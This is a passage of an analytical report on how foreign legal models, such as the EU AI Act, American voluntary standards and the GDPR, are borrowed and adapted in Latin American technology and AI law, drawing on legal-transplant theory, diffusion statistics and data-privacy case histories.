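Langer (2004), in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Translations*, examined what happened when Germany, Italy, Argentina and France introduced American-style plea bargaining, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence. He used these cases to caution against the belief that other legal systems are becoming copies of the American one. In the United States a guilty plea normally replaces the trial, but a German court must still satisfy itself that a confession is true, because German law makes the judge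 responsible for establishing the facts. Langer preferred the metaphor of "translation" to "transplant" because it draws attention to the translators, who choose among several possible versions.

The Colombian jurist Diego López Medina studied such translators in Latin America. As Gámez explains in *Presentación del libro Teoría impura del derecho*, López distinguishes the places that produce legal theory from the places that receive it. Readers in the receiving places often have only the text, without the surrounding arguments that readers in the producing places know. When López went to the United States to study, he wanted to use the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin, as Colombian reformers did, against formalism, the habit of applying legal texts mechanically. His American professors could not see why a critic would rely on two writers they considered conservative. In the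 nineteenth century, Colombian lawyers had likewise combined French and German schools of thought that were rivals in Europe.

López regards these readings as creative and argues that Latin American jurists transform what they borrow. Gámez objects that López looks mainly at theoretical texts and leaves out much of lawyers' training and practice. But López's argument applies well to AI. A bill could combine the EU's risk levels with American voluntary standards, which many of their supporters see as competing, and the result might suit the country better than either alone.

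### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tested statistically whether the way a country received foreign law predicts how well its legal institutions work. They classified 49 countries by how each first acquired a comprehensive modern legal order, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their own, while the other 39 had received theirs from abroad.

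Berkowitz and colleagues called 11 of these 39 countries receptive, meaning that they had either adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had a population that already knew its basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. Japan counted as receptive because it spent decades comparing French and German models and left room for local custom. Colombia did not qualify because it had copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators dropped a rule that companies needed state approval, apparently without considering why it was there, and brought it back later in the century, when most other countries were abandoning it. Argentina and Chile counted as receptive, but Brazil, Mexico and Peru did not.

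The outcome was an index of "legality", which combined ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the state would seize property or break contracts. Scores ran from 8.5 to 21.9. The statistical model, with rounded figures, was:

Legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if unreceptive) − 2.1 (if the law is of French type) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

Chile and Colombia both have French-type law, and neither belonged to the OECD at the time, so the gap between the model's predicted scores, about 14.7 for Chile and 11.7 for Colombia, comes entirely from how they received their law. Receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law. Poor reception had a larger effect than belonging to the French family. The results held when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified doubtful cases such as Mexico and Spain, and when they used different ratings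 from 1997 and 1998.

They also estimated that Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law well. That figure deserves little trust, because the sample can barely separate the effect of good reception from that of belonging to the OECD, a club of rich countries. Only three of the 21 countries with home-grown or well-received law were outside the OECD (Argentina, Chile and Israel), and only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were in it. Some of the classifications are also awkward, since Singapore and Hong Kong count as unreceptive although both are known for effective courts. A country with capable lawyers in 1870 was probably more likely both to adapt foreign law and to have good courts a century later, so adaptation may reflect a country's legal capacity more than it creates it.

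Ranking countries by how well they received European law also raises a political objection. The legal scholar Esquirol lists "inappropriate European transplants" among the exaggerated diagnoses of Latin American law that have influenced American foreign policy and international agencies. Such rankings can easily encourage this kind of exaggeration.

Even so, the finding fits Weyland's account of pension reform, in which the countries with the fewest specialists copied Chile most closely. Berkowitz and colleagues advise governments to borrow from a country with a similar legal heritage, or to invest in legal information and training before they adopt a law. Their evidence concerns the adoption of whole legal systems, which is a much larger change than adopting a single AI statute. But the advice takes few resources to follow, and it doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect.

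### Statutes and the decrees that complete them

Britain can leave AI mostly to existing law partly because its regulators already have broad powers. In a civil-law country, officials usually need a written legal basis before they can impose a duty, and an especially clear one before they can punish anyone. A principle that a British regulator could announce in guidance would therefore have to be written into a statute. This is one reason, besides its fame, that the EU's Act is easier to borrow than the British approach.

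Legislators rarely write all the detail of a law. In most of Latin America, the president can issue regulations that carry out a law but may not contradict or go beyond it. A vague law can therefore change a great deal after the vote. Peru passed a short law to promote AI in July 2023, but the government did not set out which uses were prohibited and which were high-risk until it issued a decree in September 2025. Peru's statute bears little resemblance to the EU's AI Act, and most of the borrowing from the Act is in the decree.

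Decrees suit technical details that quickly become outdated, such as a computing threshold. But the government may issue them years late, a new president can rewrite them without a vote in congress, and a court can strike down a duty they impose without a basis in the statute. A careful drafter puts the duty, the people it binds and the penalties in the law, and leaves the numbers to the decree.

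### Constitutional rights and fast remedies

Many Latin American constitutions let individuals ask a judge for quick protection of their basic rights. The best-known procedure is the amparo, which began in Mexico in the nineteenth century. Colombia's version, the tutela, dates from the 1991 constitution. Anyone can file one without a lawyer, and the judge must rule within ten days. It applies mainly to public authorities, but also to some private parties, such as those that provide a public service or hold power over the person filing. Several countries add habeas data, a right to see and correct information about oneself.

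Judges have already used these procedures to make rules on technology. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court, acting on a similar constitutional claim, ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. The same year a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT for a tutela ruling on an autistic child's medical care. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling in 2024, found that the judge had not let the chatbot decide the case, and ordered the judiciary's governing body to issue guidelines on AI. Some of Colombia's first binding requirements on AI therefore came from a court, although the country belongs to the legal tradition that supposedly leaves lawmaking to legislatures.

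Such remedies can make a borrowed rule on AI applications stronger than the original. The EU relies mainly on public authorities to enforce its Act, whereas a Colombian who loses a public benefit because of an algorithm can go straight to a judge. These remedies do much less for frontier safety rules, because hardly anyone could show that a developer's poor testing for dangerous abilities had violated their own rights. Judges with ten days to rule and no technical staff may also reach inconsistent decisions.

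### Liability

The AI Act has no rules on compensating victims. In the EU, victims rely on national law and on a separate directive on defective products, which the EU revised in 2024 to cover software. A country that copies only the Act will have to rely on its own civil code when an AI system hurts someone.

The borrowing country's civil code may be stricter than the drafter expects. Brazil's makes a person liable without fault for harm from an activity that is risky by nature. Argentina's has a similar rule and adds that neither official authorisation nor preventive measures excuse the defendant. In an English negligence case, a company could cite its compliance with a recognised safety standard as evidence of reasonable care. In Argentina, the same evidence would not protect it from strict liability if a court decided that running the AI system was a risky activity. Courts have not settled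 that question for most uses of AI, so companies can't assume that complying with a borrowed safety rule will protect them in court.

### Regulators and technical standards

The AI Act requires each member state to designate supervising authorities but gives it some choice of which ones. Saverino and colleagues consider the Act too complex and expensive to serve as a universal template. They expect Latin American legislatures to adopt its broad framework and adapt it to local budgets and administrative capacity, as happened with data protection. Their main example is whether to assign AI supervision to an existing data protection authority or a new agency, a choice Brazil and Chile have both faced.

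The text of a statute is a poor guide to whether the regulator will be independent. Kahn-Freund warned that countries borrowing laws underestimate the difference between presidential and parliamentary government, which affects how far a government will hand decisions to an independent body. Mexico, for example, had an autonomous data protection agency grounded in its constitution, but abolished it in 2025 and moved its work to a ministry. An AI law's list of high-risk uses may matter less than whether the agency's head has a fixed term, whether the executive can easily cut its budget, and whether it can hire engineers at market salaries.

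Technical standards are a less visible part of the European system. The Act states many high-risk duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into specifications. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. These standards were late, which was one reason for the EU's own delay. A legislature that copies the duties without the standards will permanently lack those specifications.

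A country that adopts a European AI rule without the technical standards that support it can fill the gap in several ways, none of them ideal. It could adopt the European standards, but these are written by committees in which it has no vote. It could use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which is already available, but a certificate under that standard shows that a company has procedures for managing AI and is weak evidence that any particular system is accurate. Its national standards body could write its own specifications, but in most countries finding enough experts would mean taking them from the regulator or the companies it regulates. Or the law could let officials decide case by case what "appropriate" means.

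### Safety, security and other words

Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* can mean either safety or security. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the change signalled more attention to crime and national security. In Spanish, the institute's usual name stayed *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*.

Because *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security", the word can affect which part of the government takes charge. In several Latin American countries, the ministry of *seguridad* runs the police. Argentina's ministry created a unit in 2024 for "artificial intelligence applied to security", whose tasks include predicting crimes. A bill on *seguridad de la IA* could therefore be assigned to police or cybersecurity officials, even if its sponsors wanted AI systems tested for dangerous abilities.

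The Spanish word *seguridad* can mean either safety or security, and other fields have found ways to distinguish the two. International aviation bodies call safety *seguridad operacional* and security *seguridad de la aviación*, while shipping uses *seguridad* for safety and *protección* for security. An AI law could adopt either solution or define the term by listing the harms it covers. A list would also help judges who are unfamiliar with the English distinction.

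The EU's official Spanish and Portuguese texts have the same difficulty because they also use *seguridad* and *segurança* for safety. The Spanish text calls a company that puts an AI system to use (a "deployer") the *responsable del despliegue*, literally the one responsible for deployment. In ordinary legal Spanish, *responsable* can also mean liable, so a court might read more into the term than the EU intended. Brazil's Senate avoided this problem by using a different word, *aplicador*.

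European judges can compare the different language versions of the EU AI Act, which all have equal authority, and choose the reading that best fits the law's purpose. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. A court in Bogotá or Lima that applies an article copied from the Act has only one domestic text to interpret and is not required to follow the Court of Justice.

### From a voluntary safety plan to a Colombian statute

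At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies voluntarily promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. A company could rewrite its plan whenever it liked. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to comply with the plans they publish. A drafter in Colombia who wanted to impose the same duty might start with the sentence "Developers of advanced AI models shall publish a safety plan and comply with it," but would have to make a decision about almost every word.

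| Words in the draft | What the drafter has to decide | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Developers" | Whether to bind foreign companies, since the leading developers are all abroad | Cover anyone who offers the model in Colombia, and require a local representative |
| "Advanced AI models" | Whether the threshold belongs in the law or in a decree | Put the criterion in the law and the number in a decree |
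| "Safety" | Whether *seguridad* includes cybersecurity, crime or ordinary accidents | List the severe harms that the plan must address |
| "Plan" | How much the developer may choose for itself | Require tests, the results that would trigger action and a named person in charge |
| "Publish" | Which language to require, and what the developer may keep secret | Accept a plan written for California or the EU, with a Spanish summary and a confidential full copy for the regulator |

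The word "comply" causes the most trouble. The developer writes the plan and can change it, so a fine for breaching it would punish a company for breaking its own rules and reward the developer who promised the least. Colombian law also requires a statute to define administrative offences in advance, although the statute may refer to other documents if their content is clear enough. A fine for "failing to follow the plan" might not survive a legal challenge if the plan is vague.

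The drafter could avoid much of this by defining the offences directly. The law could penalize a developer that publishes no plan, leaves out a required element, makes a false statement about its tests, or departs from the plan without publishing its reasons within 30 days. California already gives developers 30 days to publish and justify any material change to their plans. In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may also face a case for deceiving consumers. Colombian consumer law makes specific claims in advertising binding, but a court might well decide that a technical safety plan isn't advertising, so the statute should not rely on consumer law.

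The obvious candidate to enforce the duty is the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, which already handles consumer protection, competition and personal data. It is attached to a ministry and has no laboratory for testing frontier models. It could check whether a plan exists and contains the required elements. If the law obliges the developer to hand over its reports to foreign authorities, the Superintendency could also compare the plan with those. It would find it much harder to judge whether the tests were any good.

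The drafter must also specify how the plan counts in a lawsuit. Colombian courts presume fault when a dangerous activity causes harm, and they might apply this presumption to AI. If the law doesn't address this, a developer will argue that following its plan proves it was careful, while the victim will argue that the plan shows the developer knew of the danger. A short clause could make compliance with the plan relevant evidence but not a complete defence.

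If the Superintendency ignores the law, a tutela would probably fail, because the risk is too general to count as a violation of one person's rights. But Colombia's constitution also lets anyone ask a court to order an authority to carry out a statute. This works only if the statute gives the Superintendency a clear task and a deadline, such as publishing a list of missing plans every six months. The procedure can't enforce provisions that require public spending, so citizens couldn't use it to make the state hire people to test the models.

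## Statistical studies of how earlier technology rules spread

A close reading of one statute can show what its drafters borrowed, but researchers have to compare many countries over many years to learn whether borrowing is common and which countries tend to do it. AI law is too new for this comparison, since few countries have binding statutes and most of those are only a few years old. The statistical evidence therefore comes mainly from studies of older rules and institutions, especially data privacy laws and the agencies that regulate telecoms, electricity and other industries.

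### A country's yearly chance of adopting a rule

The standard method starts with a table that has one row for each country in each year. Each row records whether the country adopted the rule that year. Once a country has adopted, it drops out of the table, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The researcher then estimates how the chance of adoption depends on the country's own traits, such as its income or political system, and on what other countries have already done:

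log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (own traits) + c × (weighted share of earlier adopters)

Here p is the chance that a country without the rule adopts it this year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1. To calculate the weighted share, the researcher gives each foreign country a weight for how much it should matter, scales the weights so that they add up to 1, and adds up the weights of the countries that had adopted the rule by the previous year. The coefficient c measures diffusion. If it is zero, foreign adoptions make no difference once the model includes the country's own traits.

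Suppose a hypothetical country's own traits give it log-odds of −3, or a 4.7 percent chance of adopting the rule in any one year, and that c is 2. When countries with half of the total weight have adopted, the log-odds rise by 2 × 0.5 to −2, and the yearly chance rises to 11.9 percent. If the yearly chance stayed at 4.7 percent for ten years, the country would have about a 38 percent chance of adopting the rule in that time, compared with about 72 percent if it stayed at 11.9 percent.

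### Why the weights rarely identify the mechanism

The researcher chooses the weights, which are meant to represent a theory. For example, weights based on trade suggest competition, and weights based on a shared language suggest emulation of cultural peers. But the two sets often produce the same prediction.

Suppose the invented country does half its trade with country A, 30 percent with B and 20 percent with C. It shares a language with A and D, so the language version gives each of them a weight of one half. If only A has adopted the rule, the weighted share is one half in both versions, and both predict an 11.9 percent yearly chance of adoption. If the country then adopts the rule, its adoption supports both theories equally.

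The language and trade versions give different predictions only when a country other than A adopts. If D follows A, the language version predicts 26.9 percent and the trade version stays at 11.9 percent. If B follows A instead, the trade version rises to 19.8 percent and the language version doesn't change. Real data contain some years like these, but perhaps not many, because countries tend to trade with their neighbours, who often share their language. This overlap is considerable in Spanish-speaking Latin America.

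Even if trade weights clearly predicted the spread of a rule better than other weights, the mechanism would remain uncertain. Exporters may be competing for the same customers, officials may learn more about countries their companies deal with, or a large importing country may be pressing its suppliers to change their laws. Shared language is just as ambiguous, because it makes a foreign law easier to study, which helps learning, and also marks the other country as a peer, which encourages emulation.

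Maggetti and Gilardi accept that models of this type can reliably show that countries influence one another, but call them "quite blunt" for identifying how. Even a finding of influence needs some care, because a shared response to a new technology can look like influence in the model unless the researcher has measured the common cause.

### What 114 articles measured

Maggetti and Gilardi checked how researchers had dealt with this problem in 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. They identified six common indicators and recorded which mechanism each was supposed to measure. The table shows how often researchers used each indicator for each mechanism.

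| Indicator | What it captures | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural equivalence | Countries in similar positions, such as exporters of the same goods | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Geographic proximity | Distance or a common border | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership | Belonging to the same organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of policy | Results in places that already have it | 18 | 3 | 0 |
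| Number of previous adopters | How many others have the policy | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | How much countries trade with each other | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Only 18 of the 47 measures of learning contained any information about whether the policy had worked, which Maggetti and Gilardi regard as the minimum for a valid measure. Researchers used proximity almost equally often to measure learning and emulation, and structural equivalence almost equally often to measure emulation and competition. Two researchers could therefore get the same result from the same model and data but attribute it to different mechanisms.

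The field had improved little by the end of the period. Measures of learning and competition became somewhat more consistent after 2008, but measures of emulation did not.

Maggetti and Gilardi advise researchers to measure one mechanism well instead of several badly, and to change the design of the study if no good measure exists. One option is to compare regions within a country, where data on results are often better. They cite Volden's finding that American states were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes that had raised coverage while keeping costs low. This is much better evidence of learning than a finding that neighbours have similar programmes. But the conclusions from such a design are narrower because, unlike Peru and the EU, American states share a constitution, a language and a federal government that collects comparable statistics.

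The review can't show that any particular finding was wrong, because emulation may have occurred even if a study used a poor indicator of it. But when the only evidence is that a country's neighbours or trading partners had already adopted a rule, the mechanism the researcher names is mostly an interpretation.

### Counting data privacy laws

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025. An average of 3.3 new countries a year adopted them over the whole period, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

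The recent acceleration is larger than those averages suggest, because fewer countries are left to adopt. Greenleaf's figures imply that about 145 countries had a law in 2020. If the world has roughly 200 countries, about 55 had no law, and at 5.4 adoptions a year, each had about a 10 percent chance of adopting one in a given year. This rough estimate is similar to the yearly chance for the invented country above after half its partners have adopted.

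The count alone can't show why the chance is so high. Governments may have copied the EU's GDPR, followed their neighbours, or responded separately to the spread of smartphones and online banking. A strict law with an active regulator also counts the same as a law that nobody enforces. The count is becoming a worse measure of current activity each year. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. The standard model would miss these revisions, because it drops a country from the table after its first adoption. Studies of AI law could have the same problem quite soon, given how often the EU and others are already amending their laws.

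### Comparing the texts of privacy laws

McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the text of the laws. (Christopher Crum of the Oxford Internet Institute is not the Crum who wrote about experimentalism.) They broke each text into short sequences (n-grams) and counted how many each pair of laws shared. The Jaccard distance is the proportion of distinct sequences in two texts that appear in only one of them. If two laws contain 100 distinct sequences between them and share 40, the distance is 0.6. The cosine distance also takes into account how often each sequence occurs. On both measures, 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common.

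These numbers mean little by themselves, so McNicholas and Crum calculated them for pairs of laws whose relationship was already known.

| Pair of texts | Relationship | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | Known copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | Known influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Known influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
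| Italian hearsay rule of 1988 and the US federal rules | Known influence | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | Unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | To be explained | 0.752 | 0.386 |

Two data protection laws picked at random from around the world are thus, on average, slightly closer to each other than the first American copyright act was to its English model. McNicholas and Crum found that the texts are growing more alike as more countries adopt a simplified version of the EU's template, and that near-copies are more common than ever. About 14 percent of pairs count as near-copies by the Jaccard distance, but only 1.4 percent do by the cosine distance.

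They also found that data protection laws cluster by region more than they keep converging on the EU's text. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda, for example, both allow a company or public body to process personal data in order to administer justice. The GDPR has no separate ground for this, but Britain's 1998 Data Protection Act did, so the Caribbean states may have borrowed from Britain or from each other. Zambia and Zimbabwe list the public interest instead. Laws also differ within regions. Zambia requires an impact assessment in three situations that closely follow the GDPR's list, while Zimbabwe doesn't require one.

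McNicholas and Crum used timing to separate emulation from learning, since only a government that wants to learn has a reason to wait for results. The four most similar pairs of data protection laws were on average only 3.5 years apart. The equivalent gap was more than eight years for gaming compacts, the agreements on casinos between American states and Native American tribes, and at least 28 years for a set of bills of rights. Pauses in adoption took up 13.5 percent of the period for data protection laws, compared with 75.7 percent for the gaming compacts and 52 percent for the systems hospitals use to classify patients. McNicholas and Crum conclude that emulation, more than learning, appears to drive many of the new laws.

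Most governments probably didn't wait for results, but the evidence for emulation specifically is weaker. An average over four pairs is a small basis for a claim about well over a hundred laws. Governments may also learn quickly about some things, such as whether a law passes easily or annoys exporters. And by 2018 they could study more than twenty years of European data protection, since the GDPR replaced a directive from 1995. A short gap between two copies doesn't prove that the second government ignored this experience.

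McNicholas and Crum define imitation as copying without waiting for outcomes. But a government that wants access to European data, or fears that a rival will get it first, wouldn't wait either. Quick adoption can therefore be evidence against careful learning, but it can't distinguish imitation from coercion or competition.

Text comparison also misses influence when the borrowing country rewords the rule. A high distance between two texts is therefore poor evidence that they are independent, although a low distance is good evidence of borrowing. Italy's hearsay rule, for example, drew on the American one, yet their wording differs almost as much as that of the unrelated tax rules. Part of the reason may be that Italian lawyers rewrote the idea for their own system, which is what Langer meant by translation.

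### Regulatory agencies in Latin America

Levi-Faur and Jordana (2004), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Latin America*, came closer to the standard model. They recorded when 19 Latin American countries created autonomous regulators, or strengthened existing ones, in 12 sectors between 1979 and 2002. The sectors included telecoms, electricity, central banking, the environment and food safety, so only part of the study concerns technology. These countries had 15 such agencies in 1988 and 134 in 2002, about 60 percent of the possible total. Sixty of the agencies date from 1993 to 1996.

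Most studies of diffusion test whether countries follow one another. Levi-Faur and Jordana also tested whether reform spreads between sectors within a country. A government that has created an electricity regulator may find it natural to create one for water. Alternatively, telecoms officials may watch their counterparts abroad, so that reform spreads between countries within the same sector. For every country, sector and year, the model therefore included the number of agencies in the same sector elsewhere, the number in other sectors at home, and the total in the region. It used plain counts instead of weighted shares, with squared terms that let the effect level off.

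Both channels mattered, but the sectoral one was stronger. In Levi-Faur and Jordana's simplest model, with everything else held constant, the odds of a new agency were about seven times as high when five agencies already existed in the same sector abroad as when none did. Five agencies in other sectors at home multiplied the odds by about two and a half. They then added measures of democracy and privatization, which cut the observations from 2,350 to 1,276. The sectoral effect remained strong, but the domestic effect was no longer statistically significant.

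This matters for AI because a law on AI has no obvious sector. Data protection officials drafting one may look to their counterparts in Europe, while officials in a ministry of industry or a cybersecurity agency would have other contacts. Which body drafts the law could therefore affect which foreign model the country follows. The study makes that a reasonable guess, although it has no data on AI or on who talked to whom.

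Levi-Faur and Jordana tested for learning by combining the number of agencies with economic growth, foreign investment and private investment. Higher growth made new agencies less likely, more foreign investment made them more likely, and private investment had no clear effect. These figures describe whole economies, and a telecoms regulator has little influence on national growth. Levi-Faur and Jordana admit that these measures are too rough to confirm or reject learning.

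They nevertheless doubt the role of learning and favour emulation, which seems a stronger conclusion than their results allow. Their evidence for emulation is mainly the number of previous adopters. Maggetti and Gilardi, discussing a later study by the same pair, point out that this indicator doesn't identify norms directly. The same pattern would appear if officials were learning from good results in one sector abroad. The abstract of the journal version, *The diffusion of regulatory capitalism in Latin America* (2005), still describes contagion between countries and sectors but no longer mentions emulation. Gilardi (2005) reached a similar conclusion about independent regulators in Europe, where their symbolic value seemed to matter more than the functions they performed.

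The study found little sign of outside pressure. Countries that received more aid were no more likely to create regulators, apart from one weak result, and only one of two measures of debt pointed clearly towards coercion. A recent first privatization in the sector had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of creating a regulator by about 3.6. But aid and debt measure a country's general dependence, not whether a lender asked for a particular agency. If lenders pushed for privatization and the regulator came with it, their influence would be counted as an effect of privatization. The date an agency opened also doesn't show whether it had the staff, money or independence to regulate.

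### Trade gains from EU adequacy decisions

The most concrete economic reward a government can expect for adopting EU-style privacy law is an adequacy decision, the EU's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Companies in countries without one usually need special contract clauses or internal rules that European authorities have approved, and these are especially expensive for small firms.

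Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, estimated how an adequacy decision affects trade in digital services and equipment, with data from 1995 to 2018. They used a gravity model, which is based on the observation that two countries trade more the larger and closer they are. The study compared trade between each pair of countries before and after an adequacy decision, accounting for each country's economic conditions in each year and any existing trend in the pair's trade.

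Across the models Ferracane and colleagues tested, EU adequacy decisions were associated with a 6 to 14 percent increase in digital trade. But the gain came almost entirely from two arrangements with the United States, Safe Harbor (2000) and Privacy Shield (2016). Analyzed separately, these were associated with an increase of about 8 percent, while the effect of the other decisions was close to zero and not statistically significant.

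The exception, the United States, was the only partner with a clear gain, and it had not adopted an EU-style privacy statute. This makes the study harder to use as an argument for copying EU law. American companies certified that they followed a special set of principles, and the EU accepted each version of this scheme until its Court of Justice struck it down.

The result for the other countries is too imprecise to show that they gained nothing. For the narrowest definition of digital trade, the estimate and its p-value imply a plausible range from a loss of about 8 percent to a gain of about 11 percent. A gain in the upper part of that range would be well worth a new statute. The data also omit Uruguay and end before the EU's decisions on Japan, South Korea and post-Brexit Britain.

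Ferracane and colleagues separately studied Argentina, which the EU granted adequacy in 2003. They compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other Spanish-speaking Latin American countries that resembled Argentina before the decision. Argentina's total digital trade did no better than the control's. Its digital trade with countries that had adequacy did much better, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the United States.

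They read this as support for a club effect, in which countries with EU adequacy decisions trade more with one another. Some of their other estimates point the same way, although these vary with the dataset and method. The result for Argentina has other possible explanations. An EU decision makes it easier to send data from Europe to Argentina, but has no direct effect on data going between Argentina and the United States. Argentina had also sharply devalued its currency in 2002, which made its programmers cheaper for American customers. With only a few years of data before the decision, the synthetic control can't easily separate these causes.

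None of these estimates shows why any government passed its law. Ministers may have expected large gains that never came, just as the Swiss cantons cut inheritance taxes to keep rich people who weren't planning to leave. To study motives, researchers would need evidence of what officials believed adequacy was worth when they voted.

### American websites after the GDPR

The studies so far deal mostly with what governments do. The de facto Brussels effect concerns companies, and privacy seemed to be its best example, because Google and Facebook rewrote their policies for users worldwide when the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

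Frankenreiter (2022) tested whether other companies did the same by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites for almost two years, including 357 popular sites that operators outside the EU showed to American users. Between April and July 2018, about half of the American sites added at least 10 percent new text, compared with 5.6 percent of sites in an earlier three-month period. But 37.3 percent added nothing, and only 18.4 percent changed as much as Google and Facebook had. Amazon rewrote its European policies but left its American one unchanged.

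New text in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily give users new rights. Pinterest, for example, showed Americans a revised policy that listed several rights but reserved them for users in Europe. Frankenreiter's earlier draft of the study, *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, therefore also reports a hand check of 150 of the American sites' policies against nine of the GDPR's requirements. By October 2018, 52 of these sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. Fifty-eight sites promised Europeans better treatment than Americans.

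In the draft, Frankenreiter also tested whether some companies extended the new rights to everyone because separate systems were too expensive. If so, small sites should have been the most likely to use a single standard, because they have fewer users over whom to spread the expense. Sites with a large share of European visitors should also have been more likely to use one. Instead, larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. Frankenreiter suggests that reputation may matter more than cost.

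Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to contradict this. They found that 75 percent of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European sites, which they consider consistent with the cost explanation. They also found that EU rules spilled over more often at firms with a physical presence in the EU, perhaps because these firms' compliance staff carry norms and resources across borders.

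The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can publish one document for everyone and still give different rights to different readers, as Pinterest did. The 75 percent figure measures shared documents, while Frankenreiter's hand-coded results measure the rights that Americans received. The samples also differ. Frankenreiter's measure is more useful for someone in the United States who wants a company to delete their data.

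Frankenreiter's study has limits too. The GDPR could have affected any website, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and some policies might have changed in 2018 anyway. A privacy policy is also only a proxy for what a company does with data. A firm might improve its practices everywhere without promising to, or promise more than it delivers. The sample covers popular websites and American users, so it can't show what the same companies offered people in Colombia or Kenya, whose governments have less power to punish a broken promise than American regulators do.

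## Case histories of earlier technology rules in Latin America

Case histories can show who asked for a law and whether anyone enforced it, but they cover only a few countries. Statistics on privacy laws rarely show either, though they can show that adoption has sped up and that the texts resemble each other. The four histories below deal with personal data, online copyright, genetically modified crops and the basic rules of the internet. Foreign influence was strong on data and copyright, divided on crops and fairly weak on Brazil's internet law.

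### Habeas data

Latin American countries had their own legal protections against the misuse of personal data before they adopted rules modeled on Europe's. Brazil's 1988 constitution, which followed two decades of military rule, created habeas data, a court action that lets people see and correct the information that public bodies hold about them. One aim was to open the files that the dictatorship's intelligence service had kept on the regime's opponents. Colombia wrote a similar right into its constitution in 1991, Paraguay in 1992, Peru in 1993 and Argentina in 1994.

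Guadamuz (2000), in *Habeas Data*, calls the right of habeas data the Latin American response to data protection, but White & Case's *From Habeas Data Action to Omnibus Data Protection* traces the underlying idea to Germany and finds no clear explanation of how it reached Latin America. Many countries in the region were rewriting their constitutions in those years, which made a new right easy to add and may partly explain its spread.

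To use habeas data, someone has to suspect that a file exists and then sue, and winning usually corrects only that person's record. It doesn't create an agency to inspect or fine companies. European countries already had such agencies, and in 1995 the EU gave other countries a reason to create them by restricting transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

### How an adequacy decision works

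The EU's 1995 data protection directive generally let companies send personal data abroad only if the receiving country offered "adequate" protection. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, explains that this word was a compromise. Many European countries had previously required "equivalent" protection, and the directive kept that standard for EU members but set a lower one for other countries. The gap between the two standards has since narrowed. According to White & Case's *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil*, the Commission's regular reviews of Brazil will assess whether protection there is still "essentially equivalent."

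Under the GDPR, the Commission first studies the country's law and practice, including its courts, its human rights record and the independence of its data regulator. It then publishes a draft decision. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, gives an opinion, and the member states vote before the Commission adopts the decision. After that, a company in Madrid can send customer records to Buenos Aires as freely as to Paris.

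Only a country's government can secure an EU adequacy decision, which lets companies there receive personal data from Europe without special contracts. Without one, a call centre in Córdoba has to sign such a contract with each European client. Exporters therefore have a reason to lobby their own government for a stricter privacy law, which companies seldom do. The EU also keeps some leverage after granting the decision, because it can withdraw it.

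Schwartz argues that adequacy works more by negotiation than by command. His main example is Japan, whose privacy law Greenleaf had dismissed in 2014 as an illusion of protection. Japan strengthened the law in 2015, opened talks with the EU in January 2017 and obtained its adequacy decision two years later. The EU accepted supplementary rules from the Japanese regulator, some of which protect only data from Europe, without insisting that everyone in Japan receive European rights. Under these rules, trade union membership counts as sensitive data for Europeans but not for Japanese people. Japan assessed the EU's law in return, and the two sides concluded a large trade agreement alongside.

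The United States never applied for a general adequacy decision because it expected a refusal. It negotiated Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield instead. Schwartz concludes that the EU had leverage in both cases but used it flexibly, and that EU law also spread because other countries liked its content and found a single general statute easy to copy.

Japan and the United States are two of the world's largest economies, so the EU's flexibility towards them is weak evidence of how it treats smaller ones. *The EU's Digital Footprint* (Zhang, 2025) also finds that the way EU rules spread varies by country. In Japan, they spread mainly through "socialisation," meaning sustained contact with European officials and institutions. Singapore borrowed less, and mostly to stay competitive. The evidence for socialisation is fairly weak, because Zhang measures it by diplomatic dialogues and shared memberships,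 which almost any two rich democracies have.

### Argentina's early decision

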